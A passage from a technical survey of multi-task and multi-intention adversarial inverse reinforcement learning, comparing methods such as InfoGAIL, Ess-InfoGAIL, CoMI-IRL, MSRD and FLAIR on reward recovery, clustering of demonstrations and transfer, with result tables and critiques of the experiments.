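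| Pull lever | 25 | 93.2% | 52.2% (GAIL) |
| Press button | 10 | 90.5% | 69.0% (conditioned cloning) |

MPG's mean is 81.2%, which is 24.7 percentage points above the average of the last column. This comparison is demanding because the column shows the strongest baseline for each task. The best single baseline, behavioural cloning with a demonstration as an extra input, averages 40.7%. But the results vary a lot between runs. On the door-lock task, MPG's 95% confidence interval extends 31.8 points either side of its mean, so its 5.6-point lead there is little evidence that it performs better.

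The nine baselines include PEMIRL but not SMILe. The closest substitute for SMILe is a multi-task AIRL that uses MPG's demonstration-conditioned discriminator design without the distance term. It averages 26.1%, less than plain GAIL's 35.9%. This suggests that a conditioned discriminator isn't enough when there are few target demonstrations, though SMILe might do better if it could train in the related tasks' environments.

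In ablations on five of the tasks, a reward with both parts beats either part alone. Without demonstrations from the related tasks, MPG does about as well in most environments as it does with only the distance term, so most of the discriminator's benefit comes from those demonstrations. In block stacking, increasing the number of related tasks from two to four helps, but there is no further gain with eight. Adding the distance term to GAIL improves it on three of the five tasks, although the robot-arm tasks needed 200 target demonstrations for a consistent gain.

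With 200 target demonstrations, MPG averages 85% over these tasks, compared with 70% for GAIL, SQIL (another imitation method) and behavioural cloning. Liu and Zhang don't consider this a clear advantage, because that many demonstrations already cover most of the situations the policy encounters.

MPG needs few demonstrations of the target task but many environment steps. Its training curves run for 6 to 12 million steps per task, and it starts over with a new policy and a new reward for each target task. MPG therefore needs less training than PEMIRL for a single task, but not necessarily for many.

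MPG also can't perform the kind of reward adaptation that the moved-wall test requires. Liu and Zhang list as a limitation that its reward can't be reused to train a new policy from scratch, because the reward is trained alongside one particular policy. If the target environment changed, MPG would have to learn the reward again.

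## Finding intentions in unlabelled demonstrations

SMILe and MPG rely on demonstrations already sorted by task. When the demonstrations reflect a few distinct intentions, a model can sort them itself. The task variable then takes one of K values, and training should make each value represent one intention. Most such methods need K in advance, and a wrong K can harm both the sorting and what the model learns from it.

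### A code that selects the behaviour

*Multi-Modal Imitation Learning from Unstructured Demonstrations using Generative Adversarial Nets* (Hausman, Chebotar and colleagues, 2017) and *InfoGAIL* (Li, Song and Ermon, 2017) extended GAIL in nearly the same way at about the same time. Both gave the policy π(a|s, c) an extra input, a code c, usually drawn from K equally likely values.

The discriminator doesn't receive the code. It compares the whole pile of demonstrations with everything the policy does, so a policy can satisfy it while ignoring c. Both methods therefore add a network Q(c|s, a) that guesses the code from a single state and action. Apart from an entropy bonus, the policy's reward is

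log D(s, a) + λ log Q(c|s, a)

where D is the estimated probability that the pair came from an expert. The second part rewards behaviour from which Q can recover the code. Like PEMIRL's information term, it comes from a lower bound on mutual information, but it trains a policy and not a reward.

Hausman and colleagues instead start from the idea that the policy should be varied when the intention is unknown and predictable once it is known. They derive the log Q term from this idea using a version of Bayes' rule that has p(c) where it should have p(c|s). The two are equal only if the state carries no information about the intention, which is no longer true once different intentions lead to different states. The error does no harm in practice, because the trained term rewards both reaching states and choosing actions that reveal the intention, and an arm that should reach several targets needs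 both.

They tested the method on simulated robots, with the demonstrations shuffled into single state-action pairs so that nothing indicated which steps belonged together. A two-jointed arm learned to reach each of two targets, or each of four, depending on the code. A two-legged walker learned to run forward, run backward and jump about as well as the separate experts. A humanoid nearly matched its experts at running forward and balancing, but not at running backward. Without the log Q term, the arm reached only one of two targets, or two of four, the walker jumped whatever the code was, and the humanoid only balanced.

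Li and colleagues used human driving in a racing simulator, with camera images as input. In 80 demonstrations, the driver overtook another car on either the left or the right. Without any labels, Q assigned 81.9% of the expert's state-action pairs to the correct side, compared with 55.4% for k-means clustering, which is barely above chance, and 90.8% for a neural network trained with labels. Plain GAIL passed the car on the right and then swung suddenly to the left. Its discriminator scores each moment separately, so a trajectory can score well by combining pieces of both manoeuvres.

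In these tests, K usually matched the number of behaviours in the data. Hausman and colleagues also tried a continuous code, which needs no K, but it found only two of the four targets. When they gave the arm two code values but only one target, it learned two different routes to the target, although all the demonstrations reached it in the same way. The log Q term rewards differences between codes whether or not the demonstrators had different intentions.

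### Why neither method yields a reusable reward

Hausman and colleagues write the expert's reward as a function of state, action and intention, but their trained system contains no such reward function. The discriminator doesn't depend on the intention, and its output, like that of GAIL's discriminator, is close to ½ everywhere once the policy matches the experts. Only log Q depends on the intention, and it measures how easily the intention can be recognised from the behaviour, not how well the behaviour achieves the goal.

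In the five-cell example, suppose Q has learned exactly which demonstrators stop where. Stopping on either cell 1 or cell 2 identifies a cell-2 demonstrator almost with certainty, so log Q is practically the same for both cells, although their true rewards differ by one unit. A new maximum-entropy policy trained on log Q alone, with λ = 1, would stop on cells 1 and 2 in 40% of runs each and on the centre cell in 20%, whereas cell-2 demonstrators stop on cell 2 in 72% of runs. A larger λ would make the policy stop on the centre cell less often but would hardly separate cells 1 and 2.

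This agrees with Yu and colleagues' retraining test, in which new policies trained on Meta-InfoGAIL's discriminator failed in both altered environments.

### Unbalanced intentions and a few labels

Equally likely codes also cause problems when some intentions are more common than others. Suppose 90% of the demonstrations show running forward and 10% show running backward, and the policy uses each of two codes in half of its episodes. To match the demonstrations, the policy has to run forward in 90% of its episodes. If it always runs forward with one code, it must still run forward in 80% of its episodes with the other, so neither code represents running backward.

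Fu, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Ess-InfoGAIL*, make the probabilities of the codes learnable. Drawing a category at random normally blocks the gradient, so they use the Gumbel-Softmax method, which adds random noise g to the log probabilities and applies a softmax with temperature t:

c_k = exp((log p_k + g_k)/t) / Σ_j exp((log p_j + g_j)/t)

At a low temperature, c is close to a choice of one category but still varies smoothly with the probabilities p. The adversarial loss can therefore shift p towards the proportions of the categories in the data.

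They also use labels for between 0.5% and 2% of the data, because without labels the codes need not match categories that a person would recognise. For the unlabelled data, an extra term makes the encoder's classifications confident and keeps the overall share of each category close to that in p. A second, continuous code allows for differences in style within one intention.

Fu, Tang and colleagues mainly show that their method, Ess-InfoGAIL, recovers rare behaviours that InfoGAIL doesn't separate. In one test, an agent moving in a 2D plane imitates four kinds of circular path, two of them common and two rare. Ess-InfoGAIL reproduced the four as distinct behaviours, but GAIL and InfoGAIL did not. They also report better separation than their baselines on two robot arms, a walker and a humanoid. The method still outputs a policy, and its discriminator still doesn't take the code as an input.

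### Sorting first, learning rewards second

In all these methods, the same code sorts the demonstrations and determines what the model learns from them. Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026), in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object to this coupling. If K is too small, one code has to cover several intentions, and the model learns a mixture of them. Errors in the policy can also affect the sorting. InfoGAIL's Q trains on the policy's output, so if the policy never learns a behaviour, Q has no examples to recognise it from. When the final policy is poor, it is hard to tell whether the sorting or the learning failed.

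Their method, CoMI-IRL, sorts the trajectories by how similar the behaviour is, and only then learns a reward for each group. A transformer encoder reads the sequence of states and actions and summarises each trajectory as a vector z of 32 numbers. It processes every trajectory twice with dropout, which randomly disables some of its units, and so produces two slightly different vectors, z¹ and z². In its usual form, the contrastive loss for trajectory i is

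−log [ exp(sim(z_i¹, z_i²)/ρ) / Σ_k exp(sim(z_i¹, z_k²)/ρ) ]

where sim is cosine similarity, ρ is a temperature, and the sum covers all trajectories in the batch. Minimising the loss pulls the two versions of a trajectory together and pushes other trajectories away.

The encoder has no labels, so this loss also pushes apart trajectories with the same intention. In a batch of 64 with six equally common intentions, each trajectory is pushed away from about ten others that share its intention. Further losses pull short segments towards the trajectory they come from and towards each other. On the arm task Reacher, these losses raised the agreement between clusters and true intentions from 0.44 to 0.82, where 1 is perfect.

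CoMI-IRL next links each trajectory to its nearest neighbours in a graph. If the graph has disconnected pieces, each piece becomes a cluster. Otherwise, the Leiden algorithm searches for groups with more internal links than chance would produce. CoMI-IRL tries many numbers of neighbours and levels of detail, and keeps the partition that changes least when these settings change slightly. It then runs AIRL or GAIL separately on each cluster.

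The user doesn't have to specify K, but other settings influence it. One setting treats any group with less than 2% of the trajectories as noise, so a very rare intention would go undetected. Mone and colleagues also warn that the clustering becomes less reliable as the groups become more unequal in size, which is the situation Ess-InfoGAIL was designed for.

### The comparison at K = 3, 6 and 12

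Mone and colleagues compared the methods on five simulated robots. The robot arms Reacher and Pusher have six intentions each, and the other three robots have three each, with 100 demonstrations per intention. The table gives the normalised mutual information between the clusters and the true intentions, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

| Method | Reacher (6) | Pusher (6) | Walker (3) | Hopper (3) | HalfCheetah (3) |
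|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ess-InfoGAIL, K = 3 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Ess-InfoGAIL, K = 6 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Ess-InfoGAIL, K = 12 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| k-means, correct K | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Graph clustering, no encoder | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| CoMI-IRL | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Ess-InfoGAIL scores highest at the correct K on every robot. Some of the drop at larger K comes from the measure itself, since splitting each of Hopper's three intentions neatly into four classes would score only 0.61. But Ess-InfoGAIL scores 0.42, so it also mixes intentions. Duplicating the labelled trajectories to fill the extra classes may have made this mixing worse, because if the copies had different labels, the encoder had to learn conflicting labels for the same behaviour.

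The encoder matters most on Reacher and Walker, where the raw trajectories of different intentions overlap. On Pusher and Hopper, k-means with the correct K already sorts every demonstration correctly.

CoMI-IRL's score of 0.84 on Reacher understates how well it clustered the demonstrations. It found twelve clusters, two for each of the six targets, because the arm can reach a target with its elbow bent either way. Splitting six equal groups exactly in half gives a score of 0.84. The split also lets the user choose the elbow position. Ess-InfoGAIL mostly produced one position per target, and for one target the position varied between runs.

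The learned policies depend on K in a similar way. With the wrong K, Ess-InfoGAIL's returns declined on Hopper and collapsed on Pusher. Mone and colleagues describe CoMI-IRL's advantage over Ess-InfoGAIL as significant and large on all five robots, with effect sizes of at least 1.07. But their detailed results for Walker show effect sizes between 0.39 and 0.64 when CoMI-IRL uses AIRL, and no significant difference when it uses GAIL.

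The test also favours CoMI-IRL because the intentions are equally common, so Ess-InfoGAIL gains little from learning their probabilities. But Ess-InfoGAIL, unlike CoMI-IRL, had labelled data, equal to 1% of the unlabelled set.

### Better clusters, but not clearly better rewards

Mone and colleagues also compared the learned rewards with the true ones using the EPIC distance, which ignores differences due to shaping or scale. A distance of 0 means that two rewards are equivalent apart from such differences.

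| Method | Pusher | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoMI-IRL with AIRL | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| CoMI-IRL with GAIL | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| k-means with AIRL, correct K | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| k-means with AIRL, K = 12 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.58 |
| Ess-InfoGAIL, best of the three K | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The better version of CoMI-IRL learns rewards significantly closer to the true ones than Ess-InfoGAIL does on all four robots. But k-means with the correct K and the same reward learner does about as well, with no significant difference on any robot. The distance measure is also noisy. On Hopper, both clustering methods are perfect, so AIRL had the same data, but the distances are 0.56 and 0.63.

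Most of the gain over Ess-InfoGAIL seems to come from learning each reward separately, and little from the encoder. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to Ess-InfoGAIL, which was designed to produce a policy. A wrong K has less effect than the clustering scores suggest. On Pusher, setting K to 12 for k-means with AIRL raised the distance from the true rewards only from 0.35 to 0.37, while setting it to 3 raised it to 0.43. Merging different intentions did more harm than splitting them. On Reacher, however, CoMI-IRL's twelve separate rewards are further from the true ones than Ess-InfoGAIL's at K = 6.

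None of these experiments tested whether the rewards transfer to a changed environment.

### Adding a behaviour later

A model with a fixed number of intentions K has to be retrained when a new intention appears. CoMI-IRL instead continues training its encoder on the old and new demonstrations together, with a penalty for moving the old ones' embeddings from their previous positions. It then clusters the old demonstrations again, aiming for the same number of groups as before, and checks whether each new trajectory lies close to one of these groups. Old groups keep their rewards and policies. New trajectories that aren't close to any old group form new groups, and only these need a new run of AIRL.

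Mone and colleagues held back three of the six intentions on Reacher and Pusher, and one of three on the other robots. After the update, CoMI-IRL found the right number of clusters on Reacher and Pusher, counting Reacher's elbow positions separately. It created too many clusters on Hopper and HalfCheetah, but this didn't significantly hurt the policies. On Walker, it split the new behaviour into a large cluster and a small one, and the policy learned from the small one made the results more variable.

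The rule for recognising known behaviours looks too strict. A cluster's radius covers 95% of its own members, with a margin of 20%, but a new trajectory has to lie within 5% or 10% of that radius to join the cluster. If the experiments used the rule as published, many repeats of a known behaviour would count as new. The test couldn't reveal this, because all the added demonstrations showed new behaviours. The update also requires keeping the old demonstrations.

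### Inferring K without an adversary

Coupling the sorting to the rewards doesn't by itself require a fixed K. Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer K while they fit maximum-entropy rewards, using a rule called the Chinese restaurant process. The method takes one of the M demonstrations at a time and reconsiders its intention. Before looking at its content, the probabilities are

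existing intention k: M_k/(M − 1 + α)
new intention: α/(M − 1 + α)

where M_k is the number of other demonstrations currently assigned to intention k. The method multiplies each probability by how likely that intention's policy is to produce the demonstrated actions, rescales the results to add up to one, and samples an assignment. It then updates the rewards and deletes any intention left without demonstrations.

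With 48 demonstrations and α = 1, the prior probability that a demonstration belongs to a new intention is about 2%. An existing intention with 16 other demonstrations is 16 times as likely a priori, so a new intention usually appears only when the current rewards explain a demonstration badly.

Bighashdel and colleagues varied the true number of intentions in a grid world from one to six. Versions with K fixed at 2 or 5 did worse when K was wrong, and the adaptive version was less sensitive to the true number. The same held when they applied the learned rewards in newly randomised worlds, a form of reward adaptation. The user still has to choose α. Values between 0.5 and 1 worked best, while smaller values produced too few intentions and larger ones too many.

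Like MandRIL, the method needs known dynamics and repeated planning, which are practical on a 32-by-32 grid. But Mone and colleagues estimated that a related Bayesian method would take about 50 hours per sampling iteration on continuous robot tasks. A version without planning was fast enough, but on four of the five robots its clusters had no relation to the true intentions.

### What separate rewards give up

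Learning a separate reward for each cluster keeps demonstrations of one intention from distorting the reward for another, but it also means the rewards can't share data. On Reacher, CoMI-IRL divides 600 demonstrations among twelve rewards, so each is trained on about 50. Anything the intentions have in common, such as how an arm's position relates to its distance from a target, has to be learned twelve times. The problem is worst for rare intentions, which have few demonstrations of their own.

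Computation also grows with the number of clusters. Mone and colleagues report about 30 minutes for CoMI-IRL on Reacher, compared with 41 for Ess-InfoGAIL at K = 6, but they count the reward learning for only one cluster because the clusters can train in parallel. Training the twelve clusters one after another would bring the total to about three hours.

Unlike PEMIRL's continuous task variable, separate rewards also can't interpolate between goals. A goal between two clusters has no reward, and learning one requires enough demonstrations to form a new cluster and then a full run of AIRL.

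Mone and colleagues suggest using the relationships between clusters to avoid learning every reward independently. Bighashdel and colleagues already do something like this. Their reward network has five hidden layers that all intentions share, followed by a linear layer for each intention, so every demonstration helps train the features that all the rewards depend on.

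## Separating a shared reward from individual ones

Separate rewards for each intention leave out what the demonstrators have in common. Tennis players all want to win the point, whether they rush to the net or wait at the baseline. A method can represent this shared goal by writing each reward as the sum of a part that all demonstrations share and a part that varies. The shared part might also be useful for a new demonstrator or a new task.

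### One goal, several styles

Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, introduced multi-strategy reward distillation (MSRD) for demonstrators who pursue the same goal in different styles. The reward for style i is

R_i(s, a) = R₀(s, a) + α_i S_i(s, a)

where R₀ is the task reward, S_i is the strategy reward and α_i is a weight that the user sets. Each style has its own policy π_i. The user has to label each demonstration with its style, though a clustering method could supply the labels.

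MSRD uses R_i in place of f in AIRL's discriminator, so D_i = exp R_i / (exp R_i + π_i). The discriminator's objective is

maximise Σ_i ( E_expert i[log D_i] + E_π_i[log(1 − D_i)] − α_i E|S_i(s, a)| )

The first two terms are AIRL's usual objective for one style. The third term penalizes large strategy rewards. Without it, each S_i could learn a complete reward by itself while R₀ stayed at zero. If 20 styles all need the same piece of reward, that piece is penalized 20 times when it is stored in the strategy rewards and not at all when it is stored in R₀.

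Chen, Paleja and colleagues first considered learning each R_i with its own network and penalizing its distance from R₀. But the penalty would keep every R_i close to R₀ before R₀ had learned anything useful. Writing R_i as a sum lets R₀ learn directly from the discriminator's loss.

The tests of MSRD used an inverted pendulum, which a cart has to keep upright, and a one-legged hopper, which has to move forward. The pendulum had 20 styles, such as leaning to one side, and the hopper had two, hopping and crawling. The table shows the correlation between learned and true rewards.

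| Reward | MSRD | AIRL |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward, pendulum | 0.998 | 0.51 |
| Task reward, hopper | 0.943 | 0.89 |
| Strategy rewards, pendulum (mean) | 0.779 | 0.635 |
| Strategy reward, hopping | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Strategy reward, crawling | 0.93 | 0.82 |

The pendulum's task reward shows the clearest gain. The comparison of strategy rewards is less fair to AIRL. AIRL was trained on each style separately, so its reward includes the task as well as the style, and would correlate imperfectly with the style alone even if AIRL worked perfectly. The demonstrations also suit MSRD, because they come from policies trained on a weighted sum of a task reward and a reward for being different, which is the form MSRD assumes.

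In a test on a real robot, ten people guided its arm by hand through three table-tennis strokes: push, slice and topspin. After 30 minutes of training per stroke, the robot could hit 83% of the balls fed to it. With topspin, its best stroke, it returned 90%. The learned task reward, R₀, averaged 1.476 on successful demonstrations and 1.284 on copies that Chen, Paleja and colleagues had edited to show a failed return. This suggests that R₀ captured something about returning the ball, but they didn't train new policies on the finished rewards.

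### FLAIR: a new demonstrator as a mixture of known policies

MSRD needs all the demonstrations at the start. Chen, Jayanthi and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Lifelong Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations*, extended it to demonstrations that arrive one at a time without style labels. Their method, FLAIR, keeps a set of known policies and first tries to reproduce each new demonstration by combining them. The combined policy samples an action a_j from each known policy and takes the weighted average:

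a = Σ_j w_j a_j, with w_j ≥ 0 and Σ_j w_j = 1

In table tennis, mixing topspin and slice can produce something like a push. But averaging can fail if one policy passes an obstacle on the left and another on the right, because their average may run into it.

FLAIR therefore has to test each mixture in the environment. It tries random weights, runs the resulting policy and estimates the KL divergence between the states in the demonstration and those the policy visits. If the divergence falls below a threshold, FLAIR accepts the mixture and stops searching. If the search reaches its limit without success, FLAIR trains a new policy and strategy reward with AIRL on that demonstration. It keeps the new strategy only if its policy matches the demonstration better than the best mixture did.

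The weights also help to train the strategy rewards. Suppose a demonstration has weight w on strategy j. FLAIR then trains S_j so that

exp(total S_j on this demonstration) = w · exp(total S_j on strategy j's own demonstration)

With w = 0.5, the mixed demonstration should score about 0.69 less than the pure one. Chen, Jayanthi and colleagues derive this rule by assuming that w equals the ratio of the two demonstrations' probabilities under S_j. A weight used to average actions need not equal that ratio, so the rule is better understood as a heuristic. The rule still helps the strategy rewards distinguish styles. On the pendulum, the distance between the mixture weights and those predicted from the rewards fell from 0.43 to 0.03.

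### What FLAIR's adaptation costs

FLAIR needs one demonstration per user. Its mixture search took 77% fewer episodes than AIRL and 79% fewer than MSRD to model a demonstration equally well. These figures exclude three of AIRL's ten policies and four of MSRD's, which didn't reach FLAIR's level even after 10,000 episodes.

FLAIR saves episodes only when a mixture of existing strategies is good enough. On the pendulum, the search for a mixture can use up to 2,000 episodes. If it fails, training a new strategy takes another 600 rounds of AIRL, or about 6,000 episodes at the listed ten per round. From ten demonstrations, FLAIR created an average of 6.3 strategies on the pendulum, 5.3 on a lunar lander and 3.3 on a two-legged walker, so most of the pendulum demonstrations still needed a new strategy.

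Once FLAIR has three strategies, it also updates its rewards and known policies after each demonstration. On the pendulum, this takes 400 rounds of MSRD. If each round uses ten episodes, that adds at least 4,000 episodes, twice the limit on the search. The reported saving doesn't include these updates, though a user who only wants the mixture policy wouldn't have to wait for them.

FLAIR should need less training per demonstrator as its set of policies grows. In a longer test with 100 demonstrations, it needed only 17, 10 and 6 strategies in the three environments. But Chen, Jayanthi and colleagues generated 95 of these demonstrations by mixing five base policies, so the test shows how FLAIR scales when its central assumption holds, that demonstrators mix a few shared strategies.

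A table-tennis experiment with 28 participants is better evidence that mixtures can fit real users. The robot had learned four strokes from one earlier demonstrator, and the experimenters prepared 20 mixtures of them. For each participant, they picked the mixture closest to that person's demonstration and compared it with a policy trained from scratch in 20 episodes by copying the demonstration and correcting drift. (AIRL produced nothing usable in 20 episodes.) Participants rated the mixture 66.9 out of 80 for performing the task and 96.6 out of 120 for matching their style, compared with 56.6 and 90.0 for the other policy.

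These results all concern policies, and an accepted mixture combines old policies, so it would probably fail if the environment changed. One could combine the strategy rewards with the same weights and train a new policy on the result, but the experiments don't test this. The learned task reward was also less accurate in harder environments. Its correlation with the true reward was 0.953 on the pendulum, 0.614 on the lander and 0.582 on the walker, though MSRD did worse on the last two, at 0.586 and 0.401. Chen, Jayanthi and colleagues add that the rewards keep changing during adversarial training, so FLAIR may forget what it learned earlier.

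### Known tasks and an unknown common part

A task's goal is sometimes easier to specify than the expectations that apply across all tasks. A household robot's designers can check whether it has thrown out the rubbish, but they may not think to write down that it should close cupboard doors or save electricity. In *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024) therefore assume that each task's own reward is known and learn the reward that all the tasks share, which they call the common-sense reward.

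Let k_t be the known reward for task t and c the common-sense reward. The discriminator is

D_t = exp(c + k_t) / (exp(c + k_t) + π_t(a|s))

Each task has its own policy π_t, but all the discriminators share the network for c. Early in training, c is mostly noise and can interfere with learning the tasks. The policy's reward therefore scales c by the ratio of k_t to its maximum, so c has more weight as the policy gets better at the task.

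Glazer and colleagues used a simulated robot arm from Meta-World, a benchmark of manipulation tasks. They tried two simple common-sense rewards that don't depend on the task, one for moving part of the arm at a target speed and one for keeping the size of the actions near a target value. After learning c, they froze it and trained a new agent from scratch on c + k_t to test directly whether c was reusable.

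The test failed with a single task and a single target position. The agent trained alongside c learned the right behaviour, but a new agent didn't, even on the same task with the same target. For the speed reward, the correlation between learned and true rewards was only 0.18. Leftover shaping could lower the correlation, but it shouldn't by itself stop a new agent from learning the task. It seems more likely that c had fitted the policy it was trained with, which is the problem Gleave and Habryka found with meta-AIRL.

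More varied training produced better rewards. The table gives the new agent's speed and action size as a share of the target value, where 1 is perfect.

| Source of the common reward | New agent's task | Speed | Action size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five targets of one task | Same task, new targets | 0.82–0.93 | 0.90–0.92 |
| Five targets of one task | Different task | 0.20–0.50 | 0.43–0.63 |
| Six tasks, five targets each | Unseen task | 0.86 | 0.92 |
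| None, known task reward only | Unseen task | 0.40 | 0.52 |

Training on several targets made c reusable for new targets of the same task. More data doesn't explain this, because the five targets had 50,000 demonstrations in total and the failed single-target experiment had 60,000. A plausible explanation is that a discriminator trained against five policies at once can't fit any one of them as closely.

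On different tasks, however, a reward learned from one task did little better than no learned reward. Only a c learned from several tasks transferred to an unseen one. The correlation with the true reward was then 0.88 for speed and 0.81 for action size, and new agents still completed the unseen task in about 99% of attempts or more. A multi-task AIRL that learned the whole reward without knowing k_t completed it in only 64% to 68% of attempts, even though it had demonstrations of that task.

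This kind of adaptation needs no demonstrations of the new task or further reward updates, but someone has to write the new task's reward and train a full policy on it. The test also uses preferences that apply at every moment of every task. A rule about fragile objects would be harder to learn, because tasks without fragile objects provide no evidence about it.

### The same sum, split differently

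MSRD and FLAIR learn both parts of the sum, which creates an ambiguity that a single reward doesn't have. For any function g(s, a), one can add g to the shared part and subtract it from every individual part:

R_i = (R₀ + g) + (α_i S_i − g)

The total reward for each style stays the same, and so do the optimal policies and the discriminator's predictions, so more demonstrations of these styles can't determine g. This ambiguity is harmless while the agent uses the complete reward for a known style, but it matters when someone uses R₀ alone, for example to train an agent to pursue the goal without copying anyone's style.

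MSRD's penalty chooses between splits by favouring small strategy rewards, which need not be the true ones. In the five-cell example, half the demonstrators want cell 2 and half want cell −2, so they lack the common goal that MSRD assumes. Even if MSRD has learned each group's total reward correctly, both shared rewards below are compatible with these totals.

| Reward | Cell −2 | Cell −1 | Cell 0 | Cell 1 | Cell 2 |
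|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total for the cell-2 group | −16 | −9 | −4 | −1 | 0 |
| Total for the cell −2 group | 0 | −1 | −4 | −9 | −16 |
| Shared part: average of the totals | −8 | −5 | −4 | −5 | −8 |
| Shared part: lowest MSRD penalty | 0 | −1 | −4 | −1 | 0 |

The average makes the centre look like the common goal, although hardly anyone stops there. MSRD's penalty weights each strategy reward by how often that strategy's policy visits a state, so the shared value that minimizes this penalty in each cell is the total reward of the group that stops there more often. Using the average as the shared reward gives each group an expected penalty of about 6.8, compared with less than 0.001 for the last row. An agent that follows the last row alone stops at each end 36% of the time, as does one trained on the pooled demonstrations.

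A milder version of this can happen when the demonstrators do share a goal. In states that only one style visits, the penalty pushes that style's preferences into the task reward. Changing α_i doesn't help, because the penalty always equals the average size of α_i S_i, the strategy reward's whole contribution. The problem is smaller when varied styles visit the same states, because one shared function can't fit all their individual preferences. But if every pendulum demonstrator leaned slightly to the left, no method could tell from the demonstrations whether leaning left was part of the task.

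FLAIR keeps MSRD's penalty and adds a rule about mixture weights. The rule excludes some choices of g, because moving g out of the strategy rewards generally changes how they score one demonstration relative to another. However, it bases the split on the weights used to average actions, and these don't indicate which part of a reward is the goal. On the pendulum, the task reward's correlation with the true reward was 0.953 with the rule and 0.954 without it.

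Glazer and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by fixing the individual rewards k_t in advance, so any change to the shared reward c changes the total. This requires k_t to have the right scale as well as the right goal. If the expert values the task twice as much as k_t implies, c has to make up the missing half and is therefore wrong. Having several tasks helps here too, since one shared c can't absorb a different error for each task.

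The idea of adding known task rewards to an unknown preference is older. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that acts for the same person in a sequence of tasks and gets a demonstration whenever its behaviour surprises that person. They present this partly as a way to address the problem that behaviour in one task can't identify a reward. A person who gives up three points of task reward to avoid breaking a vase must value the vase at three points or more, and a task that offers five points for breaking it can narrow the estimate further. Woodworth, Ferrari and colleagues (2018), in *Preference Learning in Assistive Robotics*, infer such preferences by watching a user perform various tasks. According to Chen, Paleja and colleagues, this method also learns the relative weight of task and preference, but still needs to know the task reward.

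### Recent alternatives

Other recent methods also separate what is shared from what varies, mostly without AIRL's discriminator. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) makes the shared part a set of forbidden states and gives each group of demonstrators its own preference weights. Its method, MOCI, groups unlabelled demonstrations while it fits the weights. It then searches the states that no demonstrator visited, and forbids a state if doing so makes the demonstrations sufficiently more probable.

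In a small grid world, half the demonstrators preferred grass and half preferred rocks, and none could enter water. MOCI correctly marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked some ordinary squares that neither group had any reason to cross. The same ambiguity arises here, because each group's lack of interest in a square can look like a shared rule against entering it. Separating the groups' preferences also did little to improve the inferred constraints. Over 50 runs, the average error was 0.0233 with two groups and 0.0267 with one, a difference much smaller than the variation between runs.

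Another approach is to collect separate evidence for each part. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) gives the example of a person whose preference for safety stays the same, while the importance of distance from a stove changes with the stove's temperature. People first compare two situations on a single feature, such as distance from the stove, and the method uses their answers to learn how context changes that feature. It then learns their preferences from questions about which situation is better overall. Because each of the first questions concerns only one feature, the answers don't mix the effect of context with the person's general priorities. In simulations, the method needed a tenth as many preference queries as the baselines to reach the same accuracy, but people must answer questions instead of only giving demonstrations.

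*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) works with a set of feasible rewards and doesn't need any demonstrator to be optimal. It treats differences between demonstrators as imperfections in their performance. This suits novices attempting the same task, but it would count the table-tennis players' deliberate choice of stroke as an error.

A method can share data across experts without a shared reward component. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* assumes that the log action probabilities of N experts are combinations of k basis functions. It solves the reward problem once for each basis function and combines the k solutions into N rewards. A different basis can give the same rewards, but this ambiguity is harmless because the method never uses a basis function by itself as the common goal.

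## Tasks made of subtasks: hierarchical multi-task AIRL

The task variable m normally keeps one value for a whole demonstration, which isn't enough for tasks with several stages. Suppose a simulated runner has to speed up to half its target speed, slow to a stop, and then reach the full target speed. At a quarter of the target speed, it should accelerate in the first stage and brake in the second. If its state doesn't record the stage, a policy π(a|s, m) has the same action probabilities in both cases, and a reward r(s, m) is the same too. So the model also needs a variable that changes during the episode.

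### Options

An option is an action that lasts for several steps, such as opening a microwave. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, defines an option by the states where it can start, the policy it follows while it runs, and the probability β(s) that it ends in state s. A high-level policy picks an option, the option's low-level policy chooses actions until the option ends, and then the high-level policy picks again.

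Chen, Lan and Aggarwal (2022), in *Option-Aware Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Control*, use a simpler version in which every option can start anywhere. The high-level policy chooses an option z at every step, given the previous option z⁻:

π_H(z|s, z⁻) = β(s)·π(z|s) + (1 − β(s))·1[z = z⁻]

Here β is the previous option's probability of ending, and the last factor is 1 if the option stays the same and 0 otherwise. If an option has a 10% chance of ending and the agent then picks among four equally likely options, including the current one, it keeps the current option 92.5% of the time. In practice, a single network represents π_H and learns when to keep an option, so there is no separate β to train.

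Their method, H-AIRL, combines these options with AIRL for a single task. MH-AIRL, by Chen, Tamboli and colleagues, adds the task variable.

### AIRL with two hidden variables

In MH-AIRL, the high-level policy is π_H(z|s, z⁻, m) and the low-level policy is π_L(a|s, z, m). To apply AIRL, the method treats the state and previous option together as the state, and the new option and action together as the action. The discriminator becomes

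D = exp f(s, z⁻, z, a, m) / (exp f(s, z⁻, z, a, m) + π_H(z|s, z⁻, m)·π_L(a|s, z, m))

As in ordinary AIRL, the policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D). Two further terms encourage the policy to use m and z.

For the task, MH-AIRL uses the same mutual information term as PEMIRL, apart from a constant, but it samples m from a known prior.

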